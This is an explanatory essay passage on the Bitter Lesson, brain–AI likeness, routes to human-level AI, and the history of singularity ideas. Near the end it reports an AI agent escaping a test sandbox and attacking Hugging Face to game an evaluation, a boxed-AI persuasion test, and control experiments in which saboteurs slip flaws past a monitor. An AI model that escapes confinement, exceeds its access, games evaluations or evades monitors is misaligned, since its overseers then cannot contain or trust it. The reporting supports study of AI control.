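Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal difference learning, turned this pattern into a general claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods based on human knowledge "by a large margin". In his account, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and as computing gets cheaper, a simpler method that can use more of it eventually wins. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

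His first example was chess. Most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs based on hidden Markov models. Kurzweil later recommended the same technique for his theory of the cortex. Deep learning, which uses even less human knowledge, has since replaced those statistical programs.

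Sutton's argument is a strong objection to programming a machine with the contents of a mind, which he thought endlessly complex, but a much weaker one to studying how brains learn, since he wanted machines that "can discover like we can". He also acknowledged that vision networks still use convolution, the part of their design that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel.

Sutton's examples show a strong pattern, but he chose cases where scale had won. Researchers also had to design the general methods, including backpropagation and the transformer. Careful human choices about data still matter too. In experiments by Patel and Han, better data cut the computation needed for training far more than better models did. The lesson is a good guide to which methods will last, but not much help in finding them.

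The systems that came out of this approach are now very capable. As of December 2026, the strongest public models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 74.2 per cent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, compared with a best score of 8 per cent in early 2025. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts when choosing AI experiments. Physical tasks are harder. When Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, the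 best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

### Networks that come to resemble brains

Nobody copied these networks from brain recordings, but some of them predict such recordings well. The first strong evidence came from a 2014 vision study that Lindsay describes, in which researchers showed the same pictures to macaque monkeys and to convolutional networks. For each real neuron, they fitted a weighted combination of artificial neurons to predict its response, then tested the prediction on pictures they had held back. Networks better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons' responses better. The last network layer best predicted a late stage of the monkeys' visual system, and the layer before it best predicted an earlier stage.

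In a later experiment, researchers used a network to design unnatural images that should excite particular neurons as much as possible, and the images drove those neurons beyond their normal firing rates. This is stronger evidence than successful prediction, which could rely on patterns that happen to occur together in ordinary pictures. But the networks rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, and noise or blur usually harms them more. In one set of tests taken from research on human vision, they behaved like biological vision in only about half.

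Language models have given similar results. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared 43 of them with recordings from brain scanners and electrodes on the surface of the brain, taken while people read or listened to language. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicted brain responses from the model's internal activity, then tested it on sentences left out of the fitting. In two of the three data sets, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted, given the noise in the recordings. Models that guessed the next word better also tended to match the brain better.

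The main criticism is that a high score may have little to do with language. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same three data sets. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart look alike. The earlier method split neighbouring recordings between the fitting and testing data, so a formula could do well because of that similarity. A trivial model that encoded only closeness in time beat the language models. When the researchers kept neighbouring recordings together in the scanner data they examined most closely, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the language models had predicted. Context and sentence structure added only a little.

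The likeness is therefore real but smaller than the first scores suggested. It is probably strongest where a brain and a network have to solve the same problem, such as recognising an object from any angle. Broader claims are harder to test. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) argues that transformers and the cortex share "hierarchical attention-based processing", but that description is so general that it could fit many different mechanisms. In *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, Arbib (2025) warns that success in fitting networks to neural data should not distract researchers from finding out how the brain works.

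### Did the influence end early?

Hassabis and colleagues credit neuroscience with a large share of AI's success. Like Kurzweil, they start from the brain as the only working example of general intelligence, which they consider especially useful because the space of possible designs is enormous. In their view, neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and show that existing ones are worth pursuing. If a method works poorly but the brain turns out to use it, more work on it will probably succeed. They treat biological realism as a guide, not a requirement, and contrast their approach with the Blue Brain Project's detailed copying of neural circuits.

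Zador and 26 colleagues go further in their 2023 NeuroAI statement, calling neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave just like the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. But they concede that the guidance AI takes from neuroscience is often based on decades-old findings and that exchanges between the fields have become far less common, which they regard as a missed opportunity.

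Others think neuroscience's influence on AI ended early because AI no longer needed it. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction". Dopamine is the best example. Neuroscientists could interpret the recordings because computer scientists had already written the algorithm. The Transmitter expects the fields to keep moving apart, with AI offering more to neuroscience than it gets back.

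Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hassabis and colleagues count psychology and the study of animal behaviour as neuroscience, which lets them include reinforcement learning. Counting only measurements of nervous systems excludes the origins of reinforcement learning, but still includes the vision networks and the basic artificial neuron. Neuroscience also gave some researchers a reason to keep working on neural networks through long periods of poor performance and little funding, because they knew that a network of simple cells could think. That contribution is hard to measure. Engineers might have arrived at the same methods through statistics, but probably later.

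The record since 2012 favours the view that neuroscience's influence on AI ended early. Neuroscience clearly influenced vision networks, but it had much less influence on the transformer and almost none on scaling transformers up. Zador and colleagues have a better case on physical skills, where AI has progressed more slowly than in language and mathematics.

### Two readings of Kurzweil's claim

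Kurzweil said the most compelling way to get the software of intelligence was to reverse-engineer the brain. If that means the scanning and modelling procedure he set out in 2001, the claim has failed so far, because none of the leading AI systems was built that way. Watts's hearing model, the closest to a success, fell far short of general intelligence.

On a looser reading, reverse-engineering includes taking any useful principle from the study of brains or animals. Much more of the claim is then true, since today's models are networks of simple units that store information in the strength of their connections. But even on this reading, the dates don't fit the claim well.

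| Idea in AI | Research behind it | When that research appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | Neurons either fire or stay silent | Before 1943 |
| Adjustable connections | Hebb's theory of learning | 1949 |
| Convolutional network | Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats | 1959 to the 1960s |
| Temporal difference learning | Experiments on conditioning in animals | 1890s to the 1970s |
| Replay of stored experience | Theory of how the hippocampus teaches the cortex | 1995 |

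All of this research was available before Kurzweil published his plan. He forecast that new data from better brain scanning would supply the software, but the main advances in AI made almost no use of such data. A loose reading therefore supports him only on where some of the founding ideas came from.

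## Is copying the brain the fastest route to human-level AI?

Copying the brain is very unlikely to be the fastest route to human-level AI. The fastest route is the one that gets there earliest, given the money and talent it actually attracts. By late 2026, trained neural networks were far ahead of every form of brain copying. Brain copying still has serious advocates, who think today's systems lack something that brains have, and it could become important again if progress on trained networks stalls.

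Money and talent belong in the definition of "fastest" because only some routes earn money along the way. A language model that falls far short of a person can still write code and answer questions, so a company can sell it and spend the income on the next one. An incomplete map of a human brain has few buyers. Copying the brain would go faster with equal funding, but nobody has offered that much.

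The surest route may also not be the fastest. If copying the brain were certain to work in 2060, and trained networks had a 70 per cent chance of reaching human level by 2040 but would otherwise never do so, the networks would probably get there first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, made the same distinction in an earlier paper. He thought biology-inspired methods were more certain to succeed eventually, because they are based on studying a system that already works, but that an unnatural or hybrid design might well get there sooner.

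| Route | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reverse-engineering | Neuroscientists work out the brain's methods from measurements, and engineers rebuild them | Useful models of some sensory circuits, but no agreed account of how the cortex learns |
| Whole brain emulation | Scans capture every detail that matters, and a computer runs the copy | Complete wiring maps of a worm and a fly, but no complete simulation of either |
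| Trained networks | More computing power, better data and better training keep raising ability | Systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
| Enhancing people through computers | People and machines together outthink unaided people | AI assistants are in wide use, but direct brain links are still mainly for patients |

### Vinge's easier road

In his 1993 talk, Vinge guessed that enhancing people through computers, which he called intelligence amplification, would be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so building up from there ought to be easier than working out what people are and then recreating all of it in machines. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence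 test.

Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers later held such events, and for some years a good team could beat a machine playing alone. Chess programs then became so strong that a human partner rarely helped. The same could happen to enhancement in general, because only the machine half of the team keeps improving.

Vinge thought the internet was progressing faster than the other projects he listed and might bring on the singularity before anything else. It has been very important to AI, but in a way he did not describe, because companies trained language models on the text people put there.

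Direct links to the brain have been much slower. Vinge suggested that even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. But he noted that the faster link would require knowing the fine structure of the visual system and placing a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Enhancing people with implants therefore has to wait for much of the same neuroscience as copying the brain.

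Genetic enhancement would avoid that problem but would take a generation. A child born in 2027 would probably not start doing research until about 2050.

The enhancement that works today comes from AI assistants, such as those that have sped up work at Anthropic. These assistants are trained networks, so this enhancement speeds up the trained-network route to human-level AI and cannot reach it first.

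### How Bostrom ranked the routes in 2014

Bostrom compared the routes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the book's second chapter, he considered artificial intelligence the most likely path to minds that greatly exceed human ones. He was more guarded in his 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, where he wrote that several paths should eventually lead to such minds and that nobody knew which would do so first.

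Bostrom thought the most desirable route was to improve human thinking first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He accepted that this would not let people keep up with machines, and that it would bring superintelligence sooner, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. But he preferred to have more competent people in charge of the transition.

His next preference was building AI from mathematical first principles, which would probably force programmers to understand their creation. He compared "neuromorphic AI", which borrows parts of the brain's design without full biological realism, to copying a classmate's exam answers. He also disliked brute computing force, because either approach could succeed without deep understanding. Today's language models combine a few ideas borrowed from the brain with a great deal of computing power, so the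 leading route is close to the two he liked least.

Emulation has a different advantage, which is that it "relies less on theoretical insight and more on technological capability", as Bostrom wrote in a book quoted in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). With good enough models of single neurons, emulating a brain would require only better microscopes and faster computers. That makes progress easier to plan, but the worm's nervous system shows how much inadequate neuron models can delay it.

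AI researchers at the time disagreed about emulation. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, but 46 per cent of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did. The conference respondents were more used to thinking about human-level AI, but the conferences also attracted people who already favoured unusual routes to it.

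In a newer survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) questioned 67 people with relevant expertise about computer systems that have subjective experience. Respondents rated brain simulations as the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected AI based on machine learning to get there first. This is only indirect evidence about human-level AI, because the survey was about consciousness and the sample probably included too many people who take the subject seriously, but here also the route respondents considered surest was not the one they expected to be fastest.

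### What today's advocates would copy

Few current advocates of brain-like AI want to copy a whole brain. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, would instead copy what the brain trains itself to do. He explained this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in December 2025, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

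Engineers train a network with a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong each output is. They usually choose a simple one, such as how badly the network predicted the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many specific loss functions for different regions that turn on at different ages, which amounts to a built-in curriculum.

Marblestone uses the work of Steven Byrnes to explain how a genome could contain such a curriculum, even though evolution could not anticipate most of what a modern person cares about. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small part that steers it. Suppose a primitive circuit makes people flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Another region learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. That region can draw on everything the person knows, so it also comes to respond to the word "spider".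 A friend's warning about a spider then causes fear, although the evolved circuit cannot interpret the word. The genome therefore needs to supply only a crude detector, and learning extends it to new cases.

Marblestone also suspects that the cortex predicts more flexibly than a language model. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, whereas the cortex may be able to predict any part of its inputs from any other part, such as a sight from a sound or a plan from the reward it should bring.

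Byrnes thinks the brain uses a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. A system using model-based reinforcement learning learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and uses it to plan for reward. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, he expects superintelligent AI of this kind in 5 to 25 years, though he admits it could be sooner or later. His forecast does not depend on brain scanning, because engineers could invent such an algorithm without it.

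Jeff Hawkins, whose theory of the cortex Marcus had compared with Kurzweil's, would copy the cortical column, a small vertical block of cortex. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he proposed that each of about 150,000 columns learns its own models of whole objects, and that the columns then vote on what they are sensing. When several fingers touch a coffee cup, each finger's column has information only about the feature that finger feels and where on a cup that feature could be. By combining this information, the columns can recognise the cup at a single touch. Hawkins would leave out the older parts of the brain that supply emotions and drives, which are the parts Byrnes most wants to understand.

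All three would copy how a brain learns, but not what a particular brain has learned. Marblestone says he doesn't need to know how the cortex represents the Golden Gate Bridge, only how it learns to. This is a much smaller task than emulation, but neuroscientists still haven't worked out how the brain learns.

### How much do the brain's advantages matter?

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible. It is most worth studying for the things trained networks do worst, because it runs on about 20 watts, learns from far less data than a language model, and keeps learning throughout life.

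Electricity is not what holds up AI, even though brains use far less energy. On Nvidia H100 chips running at top speed and drawing up to about 700 watts each, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use roughly 100 million kilowatt-hours. A brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in its first 32 years, roughly 17,000 times less. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for that run would cost about $10 million, while the 60,000 chips needed to finish it in three months would cost nearly $2 billion. Engineers can also copy the trained network onto any number of machines, whereas every person has to learn from scratch. Marblestone himself calls this an obvious disadvantage of brains.

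The brain's ability to learn from less data matters more. Companies can train a model on hundreds of lifetimes' worth of text because the text already exists. Nobody has comparable records of people handling objects, or of the decisions behind a ten-year project. Networks that need a lot of data should improve more slowly in those areas, so a method that learns from a few examples would be very useful there.

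Continual learning may be the most important gap between language models and people. A new employee who spends six months at a firm comes to know its customers, its software and its unwritten rules. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can keep notes and consult them, but it doesn't absorb the job as a person does. Byrnes gave the example of founding a company and building it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help, and wrote that current language models fall "wildly, comically short" of that.

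His example shows a limit on systems that can handle tasks lasting about a day, but it does not show that the brain is the best place to look for a fix. Longer memories, better notes or frequent retraining might be enough. If they are not, engineers have strong commercial reasons to invent a better method, and they can test an idea on a network in days.

Byrnes also argues that language models learn mainly by imitation and cannot, as human societies have, work things out far beyond what people already know. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against the broadest version of this claim. In December 2025 Marblestone was unsure whether AI would manage such a proof, but he had also explained why mathematics suits these systems. A program can check a proof automatically, so a model can practise on a vast number of attempts and learn from every success. No program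 can quickly check whether a business plan is good. A narrower version of Byrnes's claim, about long projects with slow and unclear results, is still plausible.

### Birds and aircraft

The best-known argument against copying the brain is an analogy with aircraft, which do not flap their wings. People tried to imitate birds for centuries, but powered flight came after engineers separated the problem into lift, thrust and control and solved each in whatever way worked. The Wright brothers measured the lift of wing shapes in a wind tunnel and used a petrol engine to turn propellers.

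Birds contributed more to the invention of the airplane than this suggests. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliders inspired the Wright brothers, had studied birds' wings closely. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built their aircraft to twist its wings too. Orville later compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, since people notice the important details only once they know what to look for. In much the same way, researchers saw what mattered in the dopamine recordings only once they knew what to look for.

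Supporters of copying the brain have a better reply. An aircraft only has to fly, but human-level AI has to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. It would be more like a machine that can do everything a bird does, including perching on a branch, finding its own food and reproducing. In Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, the host Doug Burger raises the possibility that language models and brains are so different that each will do some things well and others badly. If so, trained networks could far exceed people in many fields for years without meeting the definition of human-level AI.

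Aircraft changed the world long before anyone built a convincing mechanical bird, and engineers had reason to add only the abilities they needed. The analogy with flight therefore strongly supports the view that trained networks will lead to transformative AI sooner than copying the brain will. It gives weaker support to the view that they will also be first to match people at everything.

### Partial insights arrive first

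Even if neuroscience holds the missing idea, researchers would probably put it to use before they could copy a whole brain. Bostrom expected emulation research to contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of his book organised by Katja Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that learning principles from the brain and copying it in detail lie on a continuum. Each advance in understanding can make simulation cheaper, improve ordinary AI, or produce superhuman performance at a particular job, all before an emulation is cheap enough to replace a person.

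For example, when Marblestone suggested in his interview that the cortex can predict any of its inputs from any others, Patel asked why engineers couldn't train an ordinary network to do that. Marblestone answered that they might be able to. Nobody yet knows whether the cortex works this way, but anyone with enough chips can already try the idea.

Grace described how emulation might still come first. Most technology improves gradually, but copying a brain would be more like picking the lock on a box of an advanced civilisation's inventions. Slow progress at picking the lock would bring no benefit until the box opened, and then a great deal at once. Christiano agreed that this could happen if scanning and computing became very good while understanding of the brain stayed poor. He thought emulation was unusually likely to cause a sudden jump, but somewhat unlikely to arrive first because of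 the chance of useful by-products.

Over the past decade, wiring maps have improved much faster than understanding of the brain, which fits Grace's scenario. But a sudden jump also requires a scan that captures everything a simulation needs, and existing maps fall well short of that.

### Will AI finish the neuroscience?

Brain mapping already benefits more from AI than it contributes to AI. The maps of the fly brain depended on better software for tracing neurons, and a map of the whole mouse brain would depend on it even more.

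Marblestone's own estimates leave little time for brain mapping to contribute to human-level AI. He wants a complete mouse connectome, a map of the steering regions of a human brain, and maps of several mammals with different social instincts. He thought this would cost hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars, a small sum beside the trillions going into chips, and could be done in about ten years with "a really big push". He said the work would matter little if human-level AI arrived by about 2027, but he expected human-level AI to take closer to ten years.

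His programme therefore depends on slow AI progress. If Hassabis is right that human-level AI is two or three years away, it will arrive before anyone has mapped a whole mouse brain. If Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is closer, researchers may have a mouse map, several comparisons between species and some years to use them, and the brain could supply an important part of the design. Patel's own forecast is now much closer to Hassabis's than to Erdil's.

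Trained networks are therefore more likely to reach human level first and then help explain the brain. Explaining it would still take time, because someone has to slice tissue, run microscopes and record from living animals, and faster thinking does not make a mouse learn faster. Schons notes that the work is also scattered across separate academic laboratories. AI could design better instruments and choose more informative experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results.

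Copying the brain could produce human-level AI before trained networks do, but this is unlikely. It would probably require progress in trained networks to stall for a long time, and a well-funded brain-mapping programme to have begun before the stall.

### What would revive the brain route?

The most persuasive evidence for copying the brain would be a training method that came from new brain measurements and beat the standard method with the same data and computing power. Its advantage would have to last or grow as the networks got larger, since the advantage of built-in knowledge did not last in Sutton's examples.

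One candidate, described by Marblestone, is to train an image classifier to predict the brain activity of a person looking at the same picture, as well as the usual labels such as "cat", which carry little information. This might push it towards the categories and similarities that people use. He mentioned an experiment in which Joel Dapello put a model of the early visual cortex at the front of an image network and improved some aspects of its performance. The result is encouraging but small, and current equipment is far from able to record enough brain activity to train a leading model.

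An emulation could also support the case for copying the brain. If a simulated mouse that nobody had tuned on maze data learned a new maze in about as many attempts as a living mouse, its builders would have captured how the brain learns as well as how it is wired. No simulation of any animal has come close to this.

The brain route would also benefit if other approaches failed. If companies had used a hundred times more computing power by the early 2030s and AI systems still could not hold a job for a year without constant correction, investors would have a good reason to fund the few billion dollars of neuroscience that Marblestone wants.

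### Could a slower route still be the better one?

Some people favour copying the brain because they think it would be safer, even if it takes longer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives one of Bostrom's reasons, which is that people have long experience of other people, so they could predict an emulated person's behaviour with everyday empathy and common sense. An emulation would only have to be safer than the alternatives. Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment* adds the hope that emulation would teach researchers enough about human nature to help them give AI human values. It also acknowledges that there is no agreement on the best way to build an emulation. At one workshop, participants rated emulation as potentially neuroscience's most valuable contribution to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible.

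Copying a mind also copies its faults. Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be clearly safer than building AI, but concluded he could not be sure. Millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from nothing might be more benign than one with a core "based on fang and talon". An emulated person could also run on faster hardware than any brain, and nobody has seen how people behave with that much power over everyone else.

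Byrnes hopes to keep the better part of human nature without copying a whole person. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12 two paths forward*, he suggests finding the circuits behind compassion and other social instincts, editing them, and building them into an AI. He thinks the circuits for sympathy and for pleasure in other people's misfortune are separate, so engineers could strengthen the first and weaken the second, though other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate. A good upbringing would not be enough for an AI without such instincts. People who raise a wolf or a chimpanzee as family sometimes get badly hurt, because the animal lacks the instincts that a human upbringing works on.

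Byrnes also explains why the result would be hard to trust. If an AI were like a person in every respect, people could predict its behaviour from their knowledge of people. But neuroscientists might understand only a fifth of the circuitry, the part that produces most human social behaviour, and the AI might have ten times as many neurons as a person and no human childhood. Its makers would then need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral feelings, and nobody has such a theory.

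The risk is greatest for AI that copies the brain's intelligence but not its motives. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* points out that such a system might think like a person but lack human motivations, which would make its goals harder to keep safe. Marblestone, explaining Byrnes's view, says that the drives a system needs to be clever, such as curiosity, are probably far fewer than those it needs to be kind. Hawkins sees less danger, since he thinks a machine without the older brain would have no desires of its own. But as Byrnes argues, a planning system that receives no reward only acts at random, so anyone who wants useful work from it has to choose a goal for it, and the danger comes from that choice.

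The expected order of events also weakens the safety case for copying the brain. Bostrom expected neuromorphic AI to come first, then crude brain copies with distorted minds, and finally a faithful copy of a person. Byrnes adds that companies would be under pressure to replace generous machines with ruthless ones. Anyone pursuing a faithful emulation for safety would therefore have to keep early findings from rivals who wanted only the intelligence.

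## How has the idea shaped the debate about transformative AI?

The idea of the singularity shaped the debate mainly by drawing in a small group of enthusiasts, whom it persuaded that machines smarter than humans might arrive in their lifetimes. Some of them went on to found or fund the organisations that now build advanced AI or study its dangers. Researchers kept asking the questions that Good and Vinge had raised, but many stopped using the word "singularity" because it had come to mean too many things. Technology executives revived the word in 2025 and 2026 to announce that the singularity had begun. It has not begun by either Vinge's or Kurzweil's definition, although parts of what each man described have come true.

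### From a mailing list to the laboratories

The Extropians, whose mailing list hosted the 1998 debate about Vinge, were the idea's first organised following. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's (2025) book criticising Silicon Valley's visions of the future, describes how Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They named it for the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. Nick Bostrom was active on the list as a graduate student. He later wrote that the list was where many people in the mid-1990s first came across transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. In 2005 he became founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which later published the emulation roadmap and employed Armstrong.

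Eliezer Yudkowsky, another member of the list, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he wanted to bring about the singularity sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and he turned to making such machines "friendly". The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

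Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised a similar alarm with a much larger audience in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. Joy traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil, who then gave him an early part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy accepted that such machines might come soon but, unlike Kurzweil, proposed that people give up the most dangerous research altogether. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology might all be able to copy themselves, so a single accident or crime could spread in a way that a bomb's damage does not. Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would take a totalitarian government to enforce and would drive the work underground, which was close to Vinge's view that nobody could stop it.

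In 2006 the Singularity Institute began holding an annual Singularity Summit, with Kurzweil among the organisers. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg also spoke at the August 2010 summit, where Kurzweil gave the genome talk that Myers attacked. They were about to found DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, an investor who supported the institute and became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

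Kurzweil also influenced Legg directly. Legg told Patel in 2023 that *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read around the start of the century, had convinced him that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially for decades, so methods able to use more of them would become very valuable. He reasoned that by the 2020s a program could train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Legg's argument kept Kurzweil's hardware argument but did not depend on reverse-engineering the brain.

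Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a similar effect in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky fiercely opposes this work, and Altman may have enjoyed crediting him with speeding it up, but DeepMind's early funding supports part of the claim. Yudkowsky's institute, which had turned to making advanced AI safe, helped to start the race to build it.

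Kurzweil joined Google at the invitation of Larry Page, its co-founder and then chief executive. He had already co-founded Singularity University, which taught entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies and was partly funded by Google. His team at Google helped to develop the short replies that Gmail suggests. Other Google researchers invented the transformer, so his appointment is better evidence of how seriously the company's founders took his ideas than of how today's AI came about.

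### Why researchers changed the words

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the word "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". People had used "singularity" in many different senses, he wrote, and it had gathered an "almost millenarian" aura of techno-utopian associations. He also wanted to separate his argument from extrapolated growth curves, although he described one striking example of such a curve.

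Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another speed-up of similar size would make it double about every two weeks, but two earlier transitions are too few to predict the size or date of a third. Bostrom noted that people persuaded by such patterns may find it hard to imagine growth that fast without minds faster and more efficient than biological ones. He put little weight on the pattern himself and thought there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously.

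The book became a bestseller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts, and it carried the new vocabulary to people who would never have attended a Singularity Summit. Elon Musk recommended it in 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Campaigners adopted the same language, as in Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*

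In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. He argued that it was not well suited to reducing the risk it worried about, and that developers might instead build "tool" AI that gives advice without acting on it. By 2016, when he ran Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Carlsmith and Cotra later wrote their reports, he had come to see advanced AI as a major priority, but he described it in different terms. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of it within twenty years at 10 per cent or more.

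Karnofsky's term does not require the AI to resemble a person. A system that ran laboratories and factories so well that the economy grew ten times as fast would be transformative but not human-level if it could not follow a joke or look after a child. This definition suits a grant-maker, who has to decide how much to spend and how soon, whatever the machine is like inside.

| Term | What it keeps from "singularity" | What it drops |
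|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Machines that design better machines | Kurzweil's general acceleration of technology, and the claim that nobody can foresee the result |
| Superintelligence | Minds far beyond human ones | Any claim about how fast they arrive or how |
| AGI | A machine that matches people | Everything that happens afterwards |
| Transformative AI | An enormous change in society | The comparison with human minds, the feedback loop and the unknowable future |

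The newer terms made the subject easier to study, because researchers can estimate the probability of economic upheaval but cannot estimate anything about a future they define as unknowable. However, the newer terms also weakened the warning in Vinge's word that plans made before the event might be useless after it, since a term like "transformative AI" makes the future sound much more like a larger version of the past. Transformative AI is also hard to recognise as it arrives, because people usually judge the size of an economic revolution in hindsight.

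### Vinge's questions become research topics

Vinge asked in 1993 whether people could avoid the singularity and, if not, whether they could guide it well enough to survive. He answered with general arguments about competition and confinement. Researchers later turned both into problems they could model or test.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competition in a 2013 report called *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Being safer slows a team down. The team with the best combination of ability and speed wins, and s is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. In the simplest version, no team knows how able it or its rivals are, and each team chooses:

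s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams, e measures how much each team would mind a rival winning, from 0 to 1, and μ measures how much differences in ability matter compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, two teams with e = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five such teams each choose 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. But two teams with e = 0.5 choose complete safety.

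The model supports Vinge's view that competition is dangerous, but not that it makes the outcome inevitable, because governments and companies can change the number of rivals and how hostile they are. In some cases, teams in the model take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, which is an awkward result for people who favour openness.

The laboratories' leaders have since argued for slowing down. According to the newsletter Telling the Future, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that companies needed to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He also called for outside safety organisations to have access to internal models, and for strong international agreements. Altman supported the proposal, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Three rivals agreeing in public is more than one would expect from Vinge's argument. But public agreement is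 easy, and Anthropic still released a more capable model in November.

Yudkowsky ran the first well-known test of confinement in 2002. He played an AI locked in a box and talked by text for at least two hours with a volunteer determined to keep it there. By his account, he persuaded three of five volunteers to let him out. He never published the conversations, so nobody else can check what worked, and five volunteers are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the results show that Vinge's prisoner might not need to think a million times faster than its captors to escape.

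In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They judged it safer than an AI that can act freely, but still dangerous. In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, took a more practical approach that they called AI control. They assumed that a capable model might be trying to sabotage its work and asked how much useful work they could still get from it. In their experiments GPT-4 wrote code, a weaker but more trusted model flagged suspicious solutions, and people checked a small number of them. Another group of researchers played the saboteur and looked for ways to slip hidden flaws past the checks. These experiments let researchers measure the trade-off between safety and usefulness, which Vinge had only described.

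In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to score better on an evaluation. Vinge had imagined a prisoner who wins its freedom by giving its captors misleading advice, but these agents got out by finding technical weaknesses. Two University of Sydney professors, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, blamed the company's poor security, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* They are right about the cause, but the incident still supports Vinge's doubts about confinement, since OpenAI had every reason to contain its agents and failed to do so.

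### The critics and the replies

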